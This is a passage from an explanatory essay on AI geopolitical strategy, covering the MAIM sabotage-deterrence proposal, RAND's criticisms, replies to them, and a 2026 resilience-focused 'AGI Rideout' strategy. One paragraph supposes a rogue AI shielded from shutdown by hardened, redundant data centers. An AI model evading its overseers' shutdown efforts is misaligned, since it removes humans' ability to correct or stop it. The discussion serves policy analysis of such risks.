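Paralysis would have to accomplish less under the plan than in a takeover, because stopping a project is much easier than stopping a society. The largest AI projects need huge numbers of specialized chips and huge amounts of electricity, so they have few vital points and are hard to hide. A delay of months might be enough if the rivals used it to catch up or negotiate.

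Critics at RAND objected that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is misleading, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM may require a country to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. The country would have to decide when a project had become too dangerous, and from outside, training a model for medical research can look much like training one for war. A mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. The country that was struck might also learn to hide its work, as Iraq did with its nuclear program.

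Defenders of MAIM can reply that a country may hold back even if it doesn't know exactly what would provoke sabotage, and that hacking gives both sides time to negotiate before anyone drops a bomb. This reasonably answers the fear of immediate war. But hacking has rarely stopped anything for long, so it may be too weak to deter a determined government, in which case MAIM would have to rely on more dangerous attacks such as bombing.

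MAIM could also make a rogue AI harder to stop. A government that expects sabotage will put its data centers underground, give them their own power and keep copies of its models elsewhere. These measures would also protect a rogue AI from people trying to shut it down.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, however quickly AI advances, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. That means making the country's AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Resilience threatens other countries less than sabotage does, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.
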